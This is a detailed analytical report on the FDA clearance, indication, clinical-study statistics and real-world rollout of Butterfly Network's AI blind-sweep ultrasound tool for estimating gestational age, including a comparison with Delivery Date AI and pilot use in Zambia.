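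The larger individual studies are more informative. When novices operate the probe, UNC's and Google's models have average errors of about 3 to 6 days before 37 weeks, and the error is larger later in pregnancy.

There is less evidence from the places that most need the method than the number of studies suggests. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a 2026 review, notes that only one of the 17 studies came solely from a country that the meta-analysis classified as low- or middle-income. In that study, by van den Heuvel and colleagues in Ethiopia, software found the fetal head in ultrasound sweeps by minimally trained health workers, measured its circumference and converted that to an age. A sonographer can check this measurement against the image, but has no measurement to check when a network outputs only an age. The method depends on head size alone,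 however, and in women at 28 to 40 weeks its estimates averaged 3.6 days too low, with a standard deviation of 9.8 days.

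## What the FDA cleared and on what legal basis

Butterfly brought its tool to the US market through a 510(k), a filing named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company had to show the FDA that the tool was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The FDA clears devices that meet this standard. Approval is a separate, more demanding process, although Reuters used that word in its headline about the tool.

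### Clearance, approval and De Novo

In its guidance on the 510(k) route, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need.

- Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, honest labelling and good manufacturing practice.
- Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries or monitoring after sale.
- Class III devices typically need premarket approval, because neither set of controls is enough or the FDA knows too little to write suitable ones. The company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

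A new type of device starts in Class III by default. A company can avoid this by naming a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on the market. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, the new device joins the predicate's class and comes under the same rules. The predicate may itself have been cleared through a 510(k), so a device's clearance can depend on a long series of earlier ones.

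To count as equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs significantly, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company must then show, usually with test data, that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that has a new intended use or raises different questions is not equivalent, even if its test results are good.

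Such a device may still qualify for the De Novo route if its risks are manageable. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency weighs the device's probable benefits against its risks and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type. If the device is Class II, the agency also writes special controls for that type. Later products of the same type can use the device as a predicate, and the conditions set during its review apply to them too.

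### Butterfly's application

The FDA received Butterfly's filing on 9 July 2025 and cleared the tool as a Class II device 261 days later, according to the clearance record *Butterfly Gestational Age Tool*. Clearance had taken 114 days for the company's iQ3 probe and 445 days for an earlier filing for the iQ and iQ+, according to the list in *Butterfly Network, Inc*. Butterfly was still enrolling women in its supporting study in February 2026, so part of the 261 days was probably spent waiting for data.

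The FDA published its clearance letter with a summary that Butterfly wrote, so the argument in the summary is the company's. The FDA accepted the conclusion but gave no reasoning in its letter.

- The hardware is the same as that of the primary predicate, Butterfly's own iQ3 system. The only change is the new software.
- The general purpose is also the same: ultrasound imaging and measurement by trained professionals.
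- The iQ3 already lets a user measure the fetus by hand and calculate a gestational age. The new tool is a similar feature.
- GE's Voluson Expert, a full-size ultrasound machine, already has an AI feature called SonoBiometry that takes the standard fetal measurements automatically.
- The tool therefore introduces no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

The GE machine can support less of this argument than the summary suggests. Butterfly calls it a "reference predicate", but under the FDA's guidance a reference device is not a predicate. A company may use a reference device to support its test methods or reference values, but not to show that its technology raises no different questions. Unless the GE machine counts as a second predicate, Butterfly has to base its case on the iQ3 and its manual calculation, and the summary's conclusion names only the iQ3.

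### Whether blind sweeps raise new questions

The FDA defines a "different question" as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. In one of its examples, a company replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser. The laser could harm the embryo by heating it, a risk the mechanical tool did not pose, so the FDA would find the laser not equivalent. In another example, a new blood glucose meter uses different technology from its predicate. The question is still how closely its readings match a laboratory's, so the company can answer it with accuracy data.

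Butterfly's best argument is that its tool resembles the glucose meter. The manual calculation and the neural network both give an age in days, and researchers can compare both with the same reference date. If the errors are about the same size, it may not matter much how the network produced its estimate.

But a sonographer taking manual measurements sees the fetus as she works, so she can reject a poor image and would notice a second fetus. The tool lacks this safeguard, which creates problems that the iQ3's calculator did not have. For example, it can give a reliable-looking age from sweeps that missed the head, or from a twin pregnancy that the user took for a single one.

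Earlier AI tools kept the safeguard of letting the user correct the measurements. Clarius OB AI, cleared in June 2024, finds the head, abdomen and femur and places measuring points that the user can move. In the clearance documents reproduced by Innolitics, Clarius states that the software does nothing a trained user could not do by hand. Butterfly would have difficulty claiming the same for its tool, because sonographers do not date pregnancies by watching blind sweeps.

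Comparing the tool with manual biometry is therefore reasonable for its output but strained for the way it works. The FDA's decision is not surprising, since the agency acknowledges in its guidance that it rarely rejects a device for raising different questions. The limits in the indication may also have helped, because a wrong age matters less if nobody is supposed to use it to manage a pregnancy. This is an inference, as the published documents do not explain where the limits came from.

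### The delivery-date software

Six weeks earlier, the FDA had used the De Novo route for another AI tool for pregnancies with uncertain dates. Delivery Date AI, from the company Ultrasound AI, uses ordinary ultrasound images to predict the day the woman will give birth. The FDA's order is dated 11 February 2026. The company announced it on 2 March, and Contemporary OB/GYN's *Ultrasound AI receives De Novo clearance for predictive delivery date technology* (2026) gives that day as the date of the decision.

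| | Delivery Date AI | Butterfly tool |
|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo | 510(k) |
| Input | Ordinary ultrasound images | Blind sweeps |
| Output | Predicted day of birth | Gestational age |
| Stage of pregnancy | 14 weeks to 36 weeks 6 days | Presumed 16 to 37 weeks |
| Role in care | Aid to clinical judgment, alongside standard dating methods | Adjunctive, and not for prenatal management or delivery planning |
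| Plan for monitoring accuracy after sale | Required | Not mentioned in the clearance letter |

A predicted day of birth is different from a due date, which is day 280 of the pregnancy. If a woman's true due date is 1 June and the software correctly predicts that she will deliver on 15 May, a doctor who mistakes the prediction for a due date will think the fetus is 17 days older than it is. The FDA lists this mistake among the software's risks. The new kind of output is probably also why Ultrasound AI needed the De Novo route, while Butterfly could cite an existing calculator.

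The FDA named two other risks: an inaccurate prediction could lead to poor care, and differences in scanning technique or equipment settings could change the output. Both would apply to the Butterfly tool almost as written. The FDA responded to the risks by setting special controls for Delivery Date AI and later devices of its type. The company must test the software on data independent of its training data, with goals set in advance and enough cases to report results for important subgroups. The software must display its limitations on the screen. After launch, the company must look for changes in accuracy and have procedures for telling users how well the software is performing. Butterfly's letter contains no comparable list.

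Stricter conditions do not make Delivery Date AI more accurate. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that the final version had an R² of 0.92, so its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the time left until birth. Much of that variation exists because some women have scans at 15 weeks and others at 35. If scans were spread evenly over the permitted weeks, an R² of 0.92 would leave errors with a standard deviation of roughly 13 days. For spontaneous preterm births, the reported mean absolute error was 20 days.

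### The indication, phrase by phrase

A device's indication is the official statement of what it is for and which patients it suits. Nearly every phrase in the Butterfly tool's four-sentence indication excludes some patients, users or purposes.

It covers "a singleton intrauterine pregnancy", meaning one fetus, in the uterus, which the tool itself does not check.

The pregnancy must be "presumed to be between 16-37 weeks", so a scan can fall within the indication even if the pregnancy is at term, as long as the user believed before the scan that it was in that range. The upper limit may include all of week 37, since Butterfly's supporting study ran to 37 weeks 6 days. UNC's 2024 trial found the model less accurate than biometry during a period that includes that week.

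The users are "qualified and trained healthcare professionals", working where healthcare is provided. This rules out a pregnant woman scanning herself at home. It does not specify training in ultrasound, whereas the indication for Clarius OB AI does. A nurse or midwife with no background in sonography could therefore plausibly qualify after learning to use the tool, though the FDA does not define the phrase. (For scans by lay users, the FDA has created a separate device type. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Pulsenmore ES*, patients can record images at home, but a professional has to interpret them.)

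The output is "adjunctive information", meaning it supplements other evidence about the pregnancy. It is also "not intended to be used for prenatal management and/or delivery planning". Taken literally, this excludes most of the reasons for dating a pregnancy. A clinician could still record the estimate beside an existing date, or order a full scan if the two differ widely, though even ordering the scan is arguably prenatal management, a term the FDA does not define.

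### The company's account of the tool

Butterfly Network's announcement describes the tool much more broadly. Its subtitle says the tool provides "critical information to guide timely care". Steve Cashman, the chief business officer, lists three uses: faster decisions in emergencies when gestational age is unknown, wider access in countries with high maternal and newborn mortality, and better access to prenatal ultrasound in rural America.

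Some of this is compatible with the indication. Much of the announcement explains why gestational age matters in general, and the FDA's indication governs how Butterfly markets the tool in the United States, not how clinics in Malawi use it. Cashman's emergency example is harder to reconcile with the indication, because a doctor who uses the tool's estimate to decide faster when a woman arrives in labour is usually deciding about prenatal management or delivery.

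Descriptions of who can scan have also gone beyond the indication. Stringer said in a UNC announcement (2023) that the tool "allows anyone to perform an ultrasound". Before the clearance, AuntMinnie's *Butterfly releases AI-based gestational age POCUS app* reported the company's view that the scan needed no provider training and so suited more users, such as midwives. Pennic (2026) wrote in *Butterfly Network Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Gestational Age Ultrasound Tool* that Butterfly was "completely de-skilling" ultrasound. Users no longer need the skill to find and measure the right image, but a trained professional is still needed to decide whether the woman is a suitable patient and what to do with an uncertain result.

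### What a US clinician may do with the number

The indication limits what Butterfly may promote, but federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its labelled purpose if they judge that this suits the patient. Kim (2026) notes in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that such off-label use is common and often essential. State licensing rules, hospital policy and malpractice law still apply, and a doctor who relied on the tool would have to justify doing so when the label advises against it.

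Suppose a woman with no records arrives in labour at a rural emergency department with no sonographer available, and the tool estimates that she is 31 weeks pregnant. The doctor may lawfully consider the estimate when deciding whether to give steroids, and it is probably better evidence than a tape measurement. But the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' widest margin for scans at this stage is 30 days either way, so the true age could be anywhere from about 27 to 35 weeks. The doctor should plan for that whole range and get a full scan as soon as possible.

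In an ordinary prenatal clinic, there is less reason to go outside the label, because the doctor can usually order a standard scan.

Kim worries that off-label reliance can become routine without anyone testing it. His example is software that the FDA cleared only to flag possible strokes for urgent review. If its alerts usually turn out to be right, doctors may start treating them as diagnoses. Similarly, a nurse could enter "29 weeks" from Butterfly's tool as a provisional figure, and a month later another clinician could read it in the record as the established age. A clinic could reduce this risk by recording the source of the estimate next to the number.

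### What "first" covers

Butterfly claims the "first FDA-cleared blind-sweep ultrasound AI tool for estimating gestational age". This appears to be correct, but it depends on the words "blind-sweep". Clarius OB AI was already measuring fetuses with a handheld probe almost two years earlier, and AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Clarius OB AI model* describes it as estimating fetal age. The GE feature that Butterfly cited in its filing also automates the measurements used to date a pregnancy.

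Medical Device Network dropped the qualification and called Butterfly the first company with US market approval for a tool to estimate gestational age. This is wrong even about Butterfly's own products, since the iQ3 already had a manual calculator. The AI tool is new in that it lets a user get an age without finding a standard view or checking a measurement.

### Criticism of the 510(k) route for AI

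Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, argues that the 510(k) route, which 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices he counts came through, is unsuitable for neural networks. Two networks with the same design can behave differently even after training on the same data, so only testing can show how well each one works. Comparing designs is more informative for catheters, because two with the same dimensions and materials will behave in much the same way. Kim cites a review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology were less accurate on data from outside their development.

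He also objects to clearing AI devices based on predicates without AI. The Butterfly tool was cleared this way, at least for its main feature, since its primary comparison is with a manual calculation. One of its secondary product codes, QIH, is among the most common for AI devices. According to Kim, the special controls for that category don't address how the AI works.

A fair criticism of the 510(k) route is that the amount and quality of testing vary from one device to the next, because no fixed standard applies to all of them. Kim goes too far when he describes the route as having no testing requirements. The law lets the FDA ask for clinical data, and the FDA says in its guidance that very few 510(k) filings rely on a description alone. Butterfly's filing included a clinical study.

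Few companies go on to test whether their AI devices improve care. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto looked for trials of 1,357 AI devices and could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* includes the comment that clearing a device does not mean "that using it makes patients better off". UNC's registered trial gives the Butterfly model more support than most AI devices have, but it did not measure patient outcomes.

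Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. As MedTech Dive reports, they found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Devices with reported clinical validation had fewer recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. They also estimated that the recall rate was about three times higher for devices with reports of incorrect use, though the uncertainty range (0.97 to 10.71 times) just includes no difference. These associations may not be causal, because companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways.

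A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' figures and remained committed to safe and effective devices. The FDA answers more fully in its guidance. It can rely partly on its earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective, and it asks for more evidence the more a new device differs from the predicate. It has also begun to write rules specific to AI. In a June 2026 order, the FDA (2026) set special controls for one type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images.

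In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, the device lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro argues that the route suits most devices because a new product must be at least as safe and effective as one the FDA has already cleared. By his older count, 98% of all devices that need review go through it. If so, the 96% share for AI devices does not show that the FDA is especially lenient with them. However, Kim's figures for recent years imply a share nearer 80% for devices in general. Shapiro's defence is strongest when the predicate does the same job in a similar way. It is less convincing for the Butterfly tool, because a manual calculator's safety record reveals little about how a neural network fails.

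### Duties after clearance

After clearance, Butterfly still has the general duties of a device maker. In its letter, the FDA lists registration, truthful labelling, a quality system and adverse event reporting. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again.

This system is more likely to catch an overheating probe than a gestational age estimate that is three weeks off. With a wrong estimate, the software will appear to have worked normally, and the clinic may never learn the true age. If a baby is born looking less mature than expected, staff may blame the mother's dates or poor growth. The clearance record shows 1,730 reports under the tool's main product code, including 25 deaths and 163 injuries, but these totals are of limited help because they cover every ultrasound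 system with that code, and the FDA has not verified that the devices caused the harm.

Butterfly must also decide whether each software update needs a new 510(k). The National Academies explain in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that a company must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. Redrawing an animation might need only an internal record, but extending the tool to twins would almost certainly need a new filing. Retraining the network, for example to raise the iQ3's estimates to match the iQ+'s, probably would too, since it could change the estimate for every patient.

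A company can avoid some repeat filings with a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain kinds of updates. Clarius has such a plan for its fetal measurement software. The FDA's letter to Butterfly does not mention one.

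## The study behind the clearance

Butterfly supported its filing with a clinical study of 111 pregnant women, each of whom was scanned with the tool and had ordinary biometry at the same visit. None of their data was used to develop the model, and none of the sites was in Chapel Hill or Lusaka, so the study is a useful check on UNC's results. It also covers the iQ3, which UNC's accuracy studies did not use.

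### Who took part

According to the FDA summary, Butterfly enrolled the women between March 2025 and February 2026, continuing for about seven months after it filed in July 2025. The FDA's letter refers to a version of the filing dated 2 March 2026, which presumably added the later results. Butterfly does not explain why it kept enrolling or say how many women it planned to enrol. Without a planned number, a company could stop enrolling when the results look good. The summary contains no evidence that Butterfly did this, but does not rule it out.

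Butterfly scanned 58 of the women at its offices in Burlington, Massachusetts, and 36 at its offices in New York. The other 17 had their scans at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia (14) and a primary care practice in Flagstaff, Arizona (3). So 85% of the data come from the company's own offices, where conditions were probably calmer than in a busy clinic.

Most of the women were healthy, and Butterfly lists no medical condition for 104 of them. The study was a fair test of the tool on larger women, since 34 had a body mass index (BMI) over 30 and only 13 had one under 25. Seventy-two of the women were white, 22 were Black and 5 were Asian.

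Seven physicians and six sonographers used the tool, and the six sonographers also did the biometry. Butterfly calls all 13 "trained" and describes none as a novice. It leaves out three details that could affect the comparison:

- **The formula for biometry.** The choice between INTERGROWTH-21st and Hadlock affects how closely the tool appears to match a sonographer.
- **The machine used for biometry.** The sonographers may have used a full-size machine or a Butterfly probe.
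- **Blinding.** The sonographers may have known the woman's dates or seen the tool's estimate before they measured.

The reference date was each woman's reported last menstrual period (LMP). Butterfly describes the women's gestational ages as "confirmed" but does not explain how. A reported LMP is a weaker reference than the early crown-rump measurement in UNC's 2024 trial. Many of the women had probably had an early scan in their ordinary care, which would have given a better reference date.

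### Errors by stage of pregnancy

The table gives the bias in days, with the limits of agreement in brackets. A positive bias means the first method named gave the older age.

| | 16–21 weeks | 22–27 weeks | 28–37 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 | 37 (38 for the iQ3) | 45 |
| Preset acceptable error | ±10 | ±14 | ±30 |
| Tool with iQ+ minus LMP | +2.6 (−6.9 to 12.2) | +2.3 (−8.2 to 12.7) | +0.5 (−18.2 to 19.2) |
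| Tool with iQ3 minus LMP | −0.5 (−10.7 to 9.7) | +0.6 (−8.8 to 10.1) | −3.1 (−20.0 to 13.9) |
| Biometry minus LMP | +2.0 (−6.8 to 10.8) | +3.1 (−6.8 to 13.1) | +1.8 (−16.7 to 20.4) |
| Tool with iQ+ minus biometry | +0.7 (−6.2 to 7.6) | −0.9 (−10.2 to 8.5) | −1.3 (−12.5 to 9.8) |
| Tool with iQ3 minus biometry | −2.5 (−8.5 to 3.6) | −2.5 (−11.8 to 6.9) | −4.9 (−14.5 to 4.7) |

For women who are exactly 20 weeks pregnant by LMP, the tool would show 20 weeks 3 days on average with the iQ+, and about 95% of the estimates would fall between 19 weeks 0 days and 21 weeks 5 days. The last two rows compare the tool directly with the sonographer, without the LMP.

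Butterfly does not report the mean absolute error (MAE), but the table allows an estimate if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Approximate MAE against LMP | 16–21 weeks | 22–27 weeks | 28–37 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with iQ+ | 4.4 days | 4.6 days | 7.6 days |
| Tool with iQ3 | 4.2 days | 3.9 days | 7.3 days |
| Biometry | 3.9 days | 4.8 days | 7.7 days |

These errors are larger than those in the 2024 trial, where the model's mean absolute error was 3.2 days before 28 weeks and 6.1 days at 28 to 36 weeks. Biometry's errors are also larger than in the trial, which suggests that the reference date partly explains the difference.

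### The preset limits

Before the analysis, Butterfly set the acceptable error at 10 days for the first stage, 14 for the second and 30 for the third. These figures match the upper ends of the accuracy ranges that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists gives for ultrasound. The 30-day figure is generous, since the College's threshold for changing a due date at that stage is 21 days. The limits of agreement for both probes and for biometry would also have fitted narrowly within 21 days.

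At 16 to 21 weeks, all three sets of limits exceed 10 days, by 2.2 days for the iQ+, 0.8 for biometry and 0.7 for the iQ3. Butterfly does not specify which statistic had to stay within 10 days, so it is unclear whether this counts as a failure.

- If it was the bias, both probes passed easily. The largest bias was 2.6 days, and its 95% confidence interval ends at 4.5.
- If it was the limits of agreement, both probes failed at this stage, and biometry would have failed too.
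- If it was the share of women within 10 days, the result depends on the share required. On a bell curve, about two of the 28 women would fall outside with the iQ+, one or two with the iQ3 and one with biometry.

The choice of measure makes a big difference. Suppose software ignored the sweeps and answered "33 weeks" for every woman between 28 and 37 weeks. If the women's gestational ages were spread evenly, its bias would be almost zero, and it would be within 30 days for 87% of them. Only the limits of agreement, at about 40 days either way, would show that it was useless.

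The real tool is far better than that, and the overshoot at 16 to 21 weeks is not alarming. With only 28 women, the true upper limit for the iQ+ could be anywhere from 9.1 to 15.3 days. It would also be odd to reject the tool for missing a standard that sonographers missed on the same women. But Innolitics, which reproduces the clearance documents, slightly overstates the result when it describes the limits of agreement as consistent with clinical standards, because that is true only from 22 weeks.

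### How much of the error is shared

At 28 to 37 weeks, the tool, used with the iQ+, and the sonographers both had limits of agreement of nearly three weeks either way when compared with dating by last menstrual period. They agreed much better with each other, so some of their error was shared.

Dividing the full width of the limits by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives the standard deviation.

- Tool minus LMP: 37.34 ÷ 3.92 = 9.5 days
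- Biometry minus LMP: 37.09 ÷ 3.92 = 9.5 days
- Tool minus biometry: 22.27 ÷ 3.92 = 5.7 days

Now split each method's error into a part that both share and a part of its own. Call the standard deviations *s* for the shared part, *t* for the tool's own part and *b* for biometry's own part. If the parts are unrelated, their squares add up. Subtracting one method from the other cancels the shared part. Using the unrounded figures:

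s² + t² = 90.7

s² + b² = 89.5

t² + b² = 32.3

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives 2s² = 147.9, so s² is about 74 and *s* is 8.6 days. Substituting back gives 4.1 days for *t* and 3.9 days for *b*. The shared part therefore accounts for about 82% of the variance in the tool's error.

The shared variance comes from both LMP errors and unusual fetal size. Only the effect of size grows during pregnancy, so the earlier scans help to separate the two. At 16 to 21 weeks, the same calculation gives a shared variance of only 15.8. Even if LMP errors caused all of that, and were as common among the women scanned later, about 58 of the 74 would remain, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.6 days from differences in size.

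This estimate is fragile because the groups are small and contain different women. A woman who mistakes bleeding in early pregnancy for a period can give a date for her last period four weeks off. One such error among 45 women adds about 17 to the variance, so three or four such errors could explain the whole difference between the early and late groups.

Google's 2022 study, *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, offers some support for the size explanation. It compared the two methods' errors at the same visit in 407 American women and found that they were also correlated. Those women's reference dates combined the LMP with early scans where available, so LMP mistakes should have mattered less. Google's model had smaller worst errors than biometry, so the two methods do not fail identically.

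The shared error limits what a clinician can learn from a second measurement. If the tool estimates 31 weeks and a sonographer then measures 31 weeks 2 days, the agreement makes a bad sweep unlikely, but a small fetus at 33 weeks could produce the same two results.

### The difference between the probes

The iQ3 estimated lower gestational ages than the iQ+ at every stage. The gap was 3.1 days at 16 to 21 weeks, about 1.6 days at 22 to 27 weeks and 3.6 days at 28 to 37 weeks. In the last group, the iQ3's estimates averaged 4.9 days below biometry, compared with 1.3 days for the iQ+.

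Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the probes at 28 to 37 weeks. Butterfly has the data to compare the probes directly but does not publish that comparison. Even if the two comparisons with biometry were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1.4 to 5.8 days. The real interval is probably narrower, because both comparisons use the same women and the same biometry.

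The most plausible cause is that the model learned from images taken with probes other than the iQ3. UNC's original training sweeps came from SonoSite and GE machines and the first Butterfly iQ. The FDA summary for the iQ3 lists a new generation of the transducer array, a new rubber lens and a top frequency of 12 MHz instead of 10. DAIC's *Butterfly Network Launches Next-Generation Butterfly iQ3 in the United States* (2024) also lists higher frame rates, a "no focus" lens and a probe face 17% smaller. Any of these could change the image's texture, brightness or field of view, which can affect a neural network's output even when a sonographer's measurement of the head would stay the same.

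A simple scale error fits the results less well. If the software treated every iQ3 image as 1% smaller than it was, a 12.4 cm head at 16 weeks would measure about 0.12 cm too small. Heads grow by 1.4 cm a week at that age, so the estimate would fall by just over half a day. At 36 weeks, a 32.8 cm head would measure 0.33 cm too small, but growth is only about half a centimetre a week by then, so the estimate would fall by more than four days. The gap between the probes should then be several times larger late in pregnancy, but it was almost as large at 16 to 21 weeks as at 28 to 37.

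How Butterfly ran the scans could also have contributed. If the operators always used the probes in the same order, for example, the second set of sweeps might have differed because the operator had just practised on that woman. This seems unlikely to produce a steady three-day shift.

Google's study offers a partial comparison. Staff scanned 155 women with both a standard machine and the original Butterfly iQ, and the MAE was only 0.45 days larger with the Butterfly. But the MAE ignores whether estimates are too high or too low, so two devices can have similar MAEs even if one tends to give higher estimates than the other. At 28 to 37 weeks, for example, Butterfly's two probes have MAEs of roughly 7.6 and 7.3 days, yet their estimates are 3.6 days apart on average.

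A consistent bias is easy to correct in principle, as Eisenkolb and colleagues note of GE's system, but for the iQ3 the right target is unclear. Adding three days to the iQ3's estimates would bring them close to the iQ+'s, but before 28 weeks they were already closer to the LMP than those from either the iQ+ or biometry. Only a study with a better reference date could show which probe is more accurate.

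For now, a clinic that owns both probes should use the same one for repeat scans. If a nurse scanned a woman with the iQ+ at 30 weeks and the iQ3 three weeks later, the second estimate would be 3 or 4 days lower than expected. A clinician could mistake that difference for slowing growth, or blame the probe and miss a real problem.

### Equivalence to sonographers

In its announcement, Butterfly Network describes the tool's results from 16 to 37 weeks as equivalent to sonographers' biometry. The 111-woman study is consistent with this in the sense that the approximate MAEs are similar. The tool with the iQ3 does slightly better than biometry after 22 weeks.

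Butterfly set acceptable errors for the tool against the LMP but reports no margin for the tool against biometry, so the study was not an equivalence test like the one UNC ran in 2024. The confidence intervals for the average difference between the tool and biometry show what margin each probe could have met.

| Tool minus biometry, 95% confidence interval for the bias | iQ+ | iQ3 |
|---|---|---|
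| 16–21 weeks | −0.7 to 2.1 days | −3.7 to −1.3 days |
| 22–27 weeks | −2.5 to 0.7 days | −4.0 to −0.9 days |
| 28–37 weeks | −3.0 to 0.4 days | −6.4 to −3.5 days |

With the iQ+, the data are compatible with an average difference of zero and rule out one much larger than 3 days. With the iQ3, all three intervals exclude zero, and the margin would have to be about 6.5 days to cover the last one. That would be difficult to call equivalent agreement with a sonographer, even if the iQ3's errors against the LMP are no larger.

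Butterfly reports in the summary that analyses by stage of pregnancy, site, BMI and type of user do not appear to show "any appreciable performance difference compared to Biometry". That is hard to accept, because a direct comparison of the two methods at 28 to 37 weeks shows a clear difference. Butterfly based its claim on confidence intervals for each method's average error. The intervals for those weeks overlap slightly, with the iQ3's ending at −0.56 days and biometry's beginning at −0.92. But overlap is a poor test when the same women had both scans, because the direct comparison removes much of the variation between women.

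The smaller subgroups provide very little evidence either way. Flagstaff, for example, had three women. If the errors there had a standard deviation of 7 days, the confidence interval for the average error would extend about 17 days in each direction.

Butterfly could run UNC's test on the data it already has. The last menstrual period would still be an imprecise reference, but the result would address the company's claim directly.

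### Untrained users

The study fits the official indication, which limits the tool to qualified and trained healthcare professionals, but it provides no direct evidence about people new to ultrasound. A sonographer making a blind sweep still knows how hard to press, how to keep the probe in contact with the skin and roughly where the fetus lies. The physicians may have had less experience, but Butterfly does not describe their training. No nurses or midwives took part.

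The results include an estimate from the iQ3 for all 111 women, and from the iQ+ for all but one, whose scan and biometry took place on different days. This suggests the tool rarely fails to give an estimate when trained operators use it. Butterfly does not report how often the operators had to repeat a sweep or start again, which would help a clinic judge how much skill the scan takes. It mentions usability testing but does not give the results or describe the users.

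The evidence on novice users comes from UNC's 2024 trial, in which they used the iQ+ after one day of training. In its summary, Butterfly cites UNC's 2022 study rather than this trial, and the accuracy figures it quotes are for sweeps recorded by sonographers. Neither the 2024 trial nor Butterfly's own study tested novices with the iQ3.

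## Use in clinics and the effect on care

Health workers in Malawi and Uganda were using the Butterfly tool almost six months before the FDA cleared it. Butterfly Network (2025) announced the launch there on 6 October 2025, while its US application was under review, but did not report the number of clinics or patients. The company said that knowing the gestational age would help clinicians time life-saving medicines or procedures.

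### Paying for the tool in poorer countries

The Gates Foundation grant, which UNC put at $17 million, requires the university to offer the model free in low- and middle-income countries. Clinics there still need a probe, a tablet, gel and trained staff. UNC also described a longer-term plan to put several such tools on a cheap, battery-powered device for novices.

A Gates-funded programme has already supplied some of the hardware. Between September 2022 and December 2024, it sent 1,000 iQ+ probes to public clinics in Kenya and South Africa and trained more than 1,050 health workers to use them. According to Butterfly, staff had performed 1.8 million scans by July 2025, at an average of 83,000 a month. That is about four scans per probe each working day. These were ordinary scans, in which the health worker reads the image.

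The Butterfly tool also runs on the iQ+. Joseph DeVivo, Butterfly's chief executive, told investors in April 2026 that the company could send it to existing probes as a software update, according to MarketBeat's *Butterfly Network Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). If the authorities in Kenya and South Africa allow it, clinics there could add the tool without buying new probes. Butterfly expects the US clearance to speed up authorisation in more African countries.

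### Availability and uptake in the United States

Butterfly had started releasing the tool in the US by the end of April 2026, when it published its first-quarter results (Butterfly Network, 2026). Access depends on the country, subscription type and software version. The company's clearance announcement includes no information about the tool's price or payment by insurers.

Uptake of the tool is unclear, because the first-quarter results include no figures for users or scans and the second-quarter highlights (Butterfly Network, 2026) do not mention it. Overall revenue is a poor measure of uptake. *Butterfly Network Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Hupp, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $32.6 million, up 52% from a year earlier, but about nine-tenths of the growth came from partnerships in which other companies build products on Butterfly's chip. Revenue from the ordinary ultrasound business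 rose 5%, and revenue outside the US fell 5%.

In the third quarter, unit sales of the iQ3 rose 8% while those of the iQ+ fell 9%. New customers are therefore increasingly buying the iQ3, and UNC and Butterfly have not tested the tool's accuracy when novices use that probe.

Butterfly Network names rural America as one of the places that need the tool. In its clearance announcement, the company states without citing a source that nearly half of rural US counties lack hospital obstetric services. Even if the figure is correct, it does not measure how many women lack a reliable estimate of gestational age, because a county with no maternity ward may still have a clinic that offers prenatal scans.

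The tool would save a rural woman a long drive only if she were making the trip just to date the pregnancy. American women are normally offered a detailed scan at about 18 to 22 weeks to examine the fetus's organs, which the tool cannot replace, and the sonographer can date the pregnancy at the same visit. The tool might help more if a woman first came to a clinic at 30 weeks and could not get a full scan for two weeks, but the label does not cover using the estimate to plan her care.

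### The Zambian pilot

The most detailed account of the tool in routine care comes from PIKABU (Piloting Integration, Knowledge and Acceptability of Baby Ultrasounds), a pilot programme in Zambia's Lusaka Province. UNC runs it with Zambia's Ministry of Health in six antenatal facilities, two in each of three districts. Gazzetta and colleagues report how many women started antenatal care at each facility in 2024. The last column is based on 250 working days a year.

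| District | Facility | New antenatal patients in 2024 | Per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chongwe | Rural health centre | 2,389 | 10 |
| Chongwe | Rural health centre | 290 | 1 |
| Kafue | Rural health centre | 334 | 1 |
| Kafue | Urban health centre | 618 | 2 |
| Lusaka | Urban hospital | 4,596 | 18 |
| Lusaka | Urban hospital | 5,514 | 22 |

Before the pilot, the four health centres had no obstetric ultrasound and sent women to a district hospital or a private provider. The two hospitals had ultrasound, but outside the antenatal clinic and only by referral, so women often waited for it or went without. The programme added the hospitals last because the scans were harder to fit into their work.

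The scanning workload differs greatly between facilities. If each scan takes five minutes, including cleaning the probe, the busiest hospital needs nearly two hours of scanning a day for its new patients alone. The two smallest health centres have about one new patient a day. If four midwives there share the scanning, each will scan little more than once a week, which may not be enough to maintain the skill.

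Most of the operators are nurses, midwives and clinical officers (non-physician clinicians). They take classes, practise on simulations and then scan patients under supervision. They learn to perform the blind sweeps and to find the fetal heartbeat on the live image. Butterfly, however, said in its African launch announcement that the tool needs no provider training.

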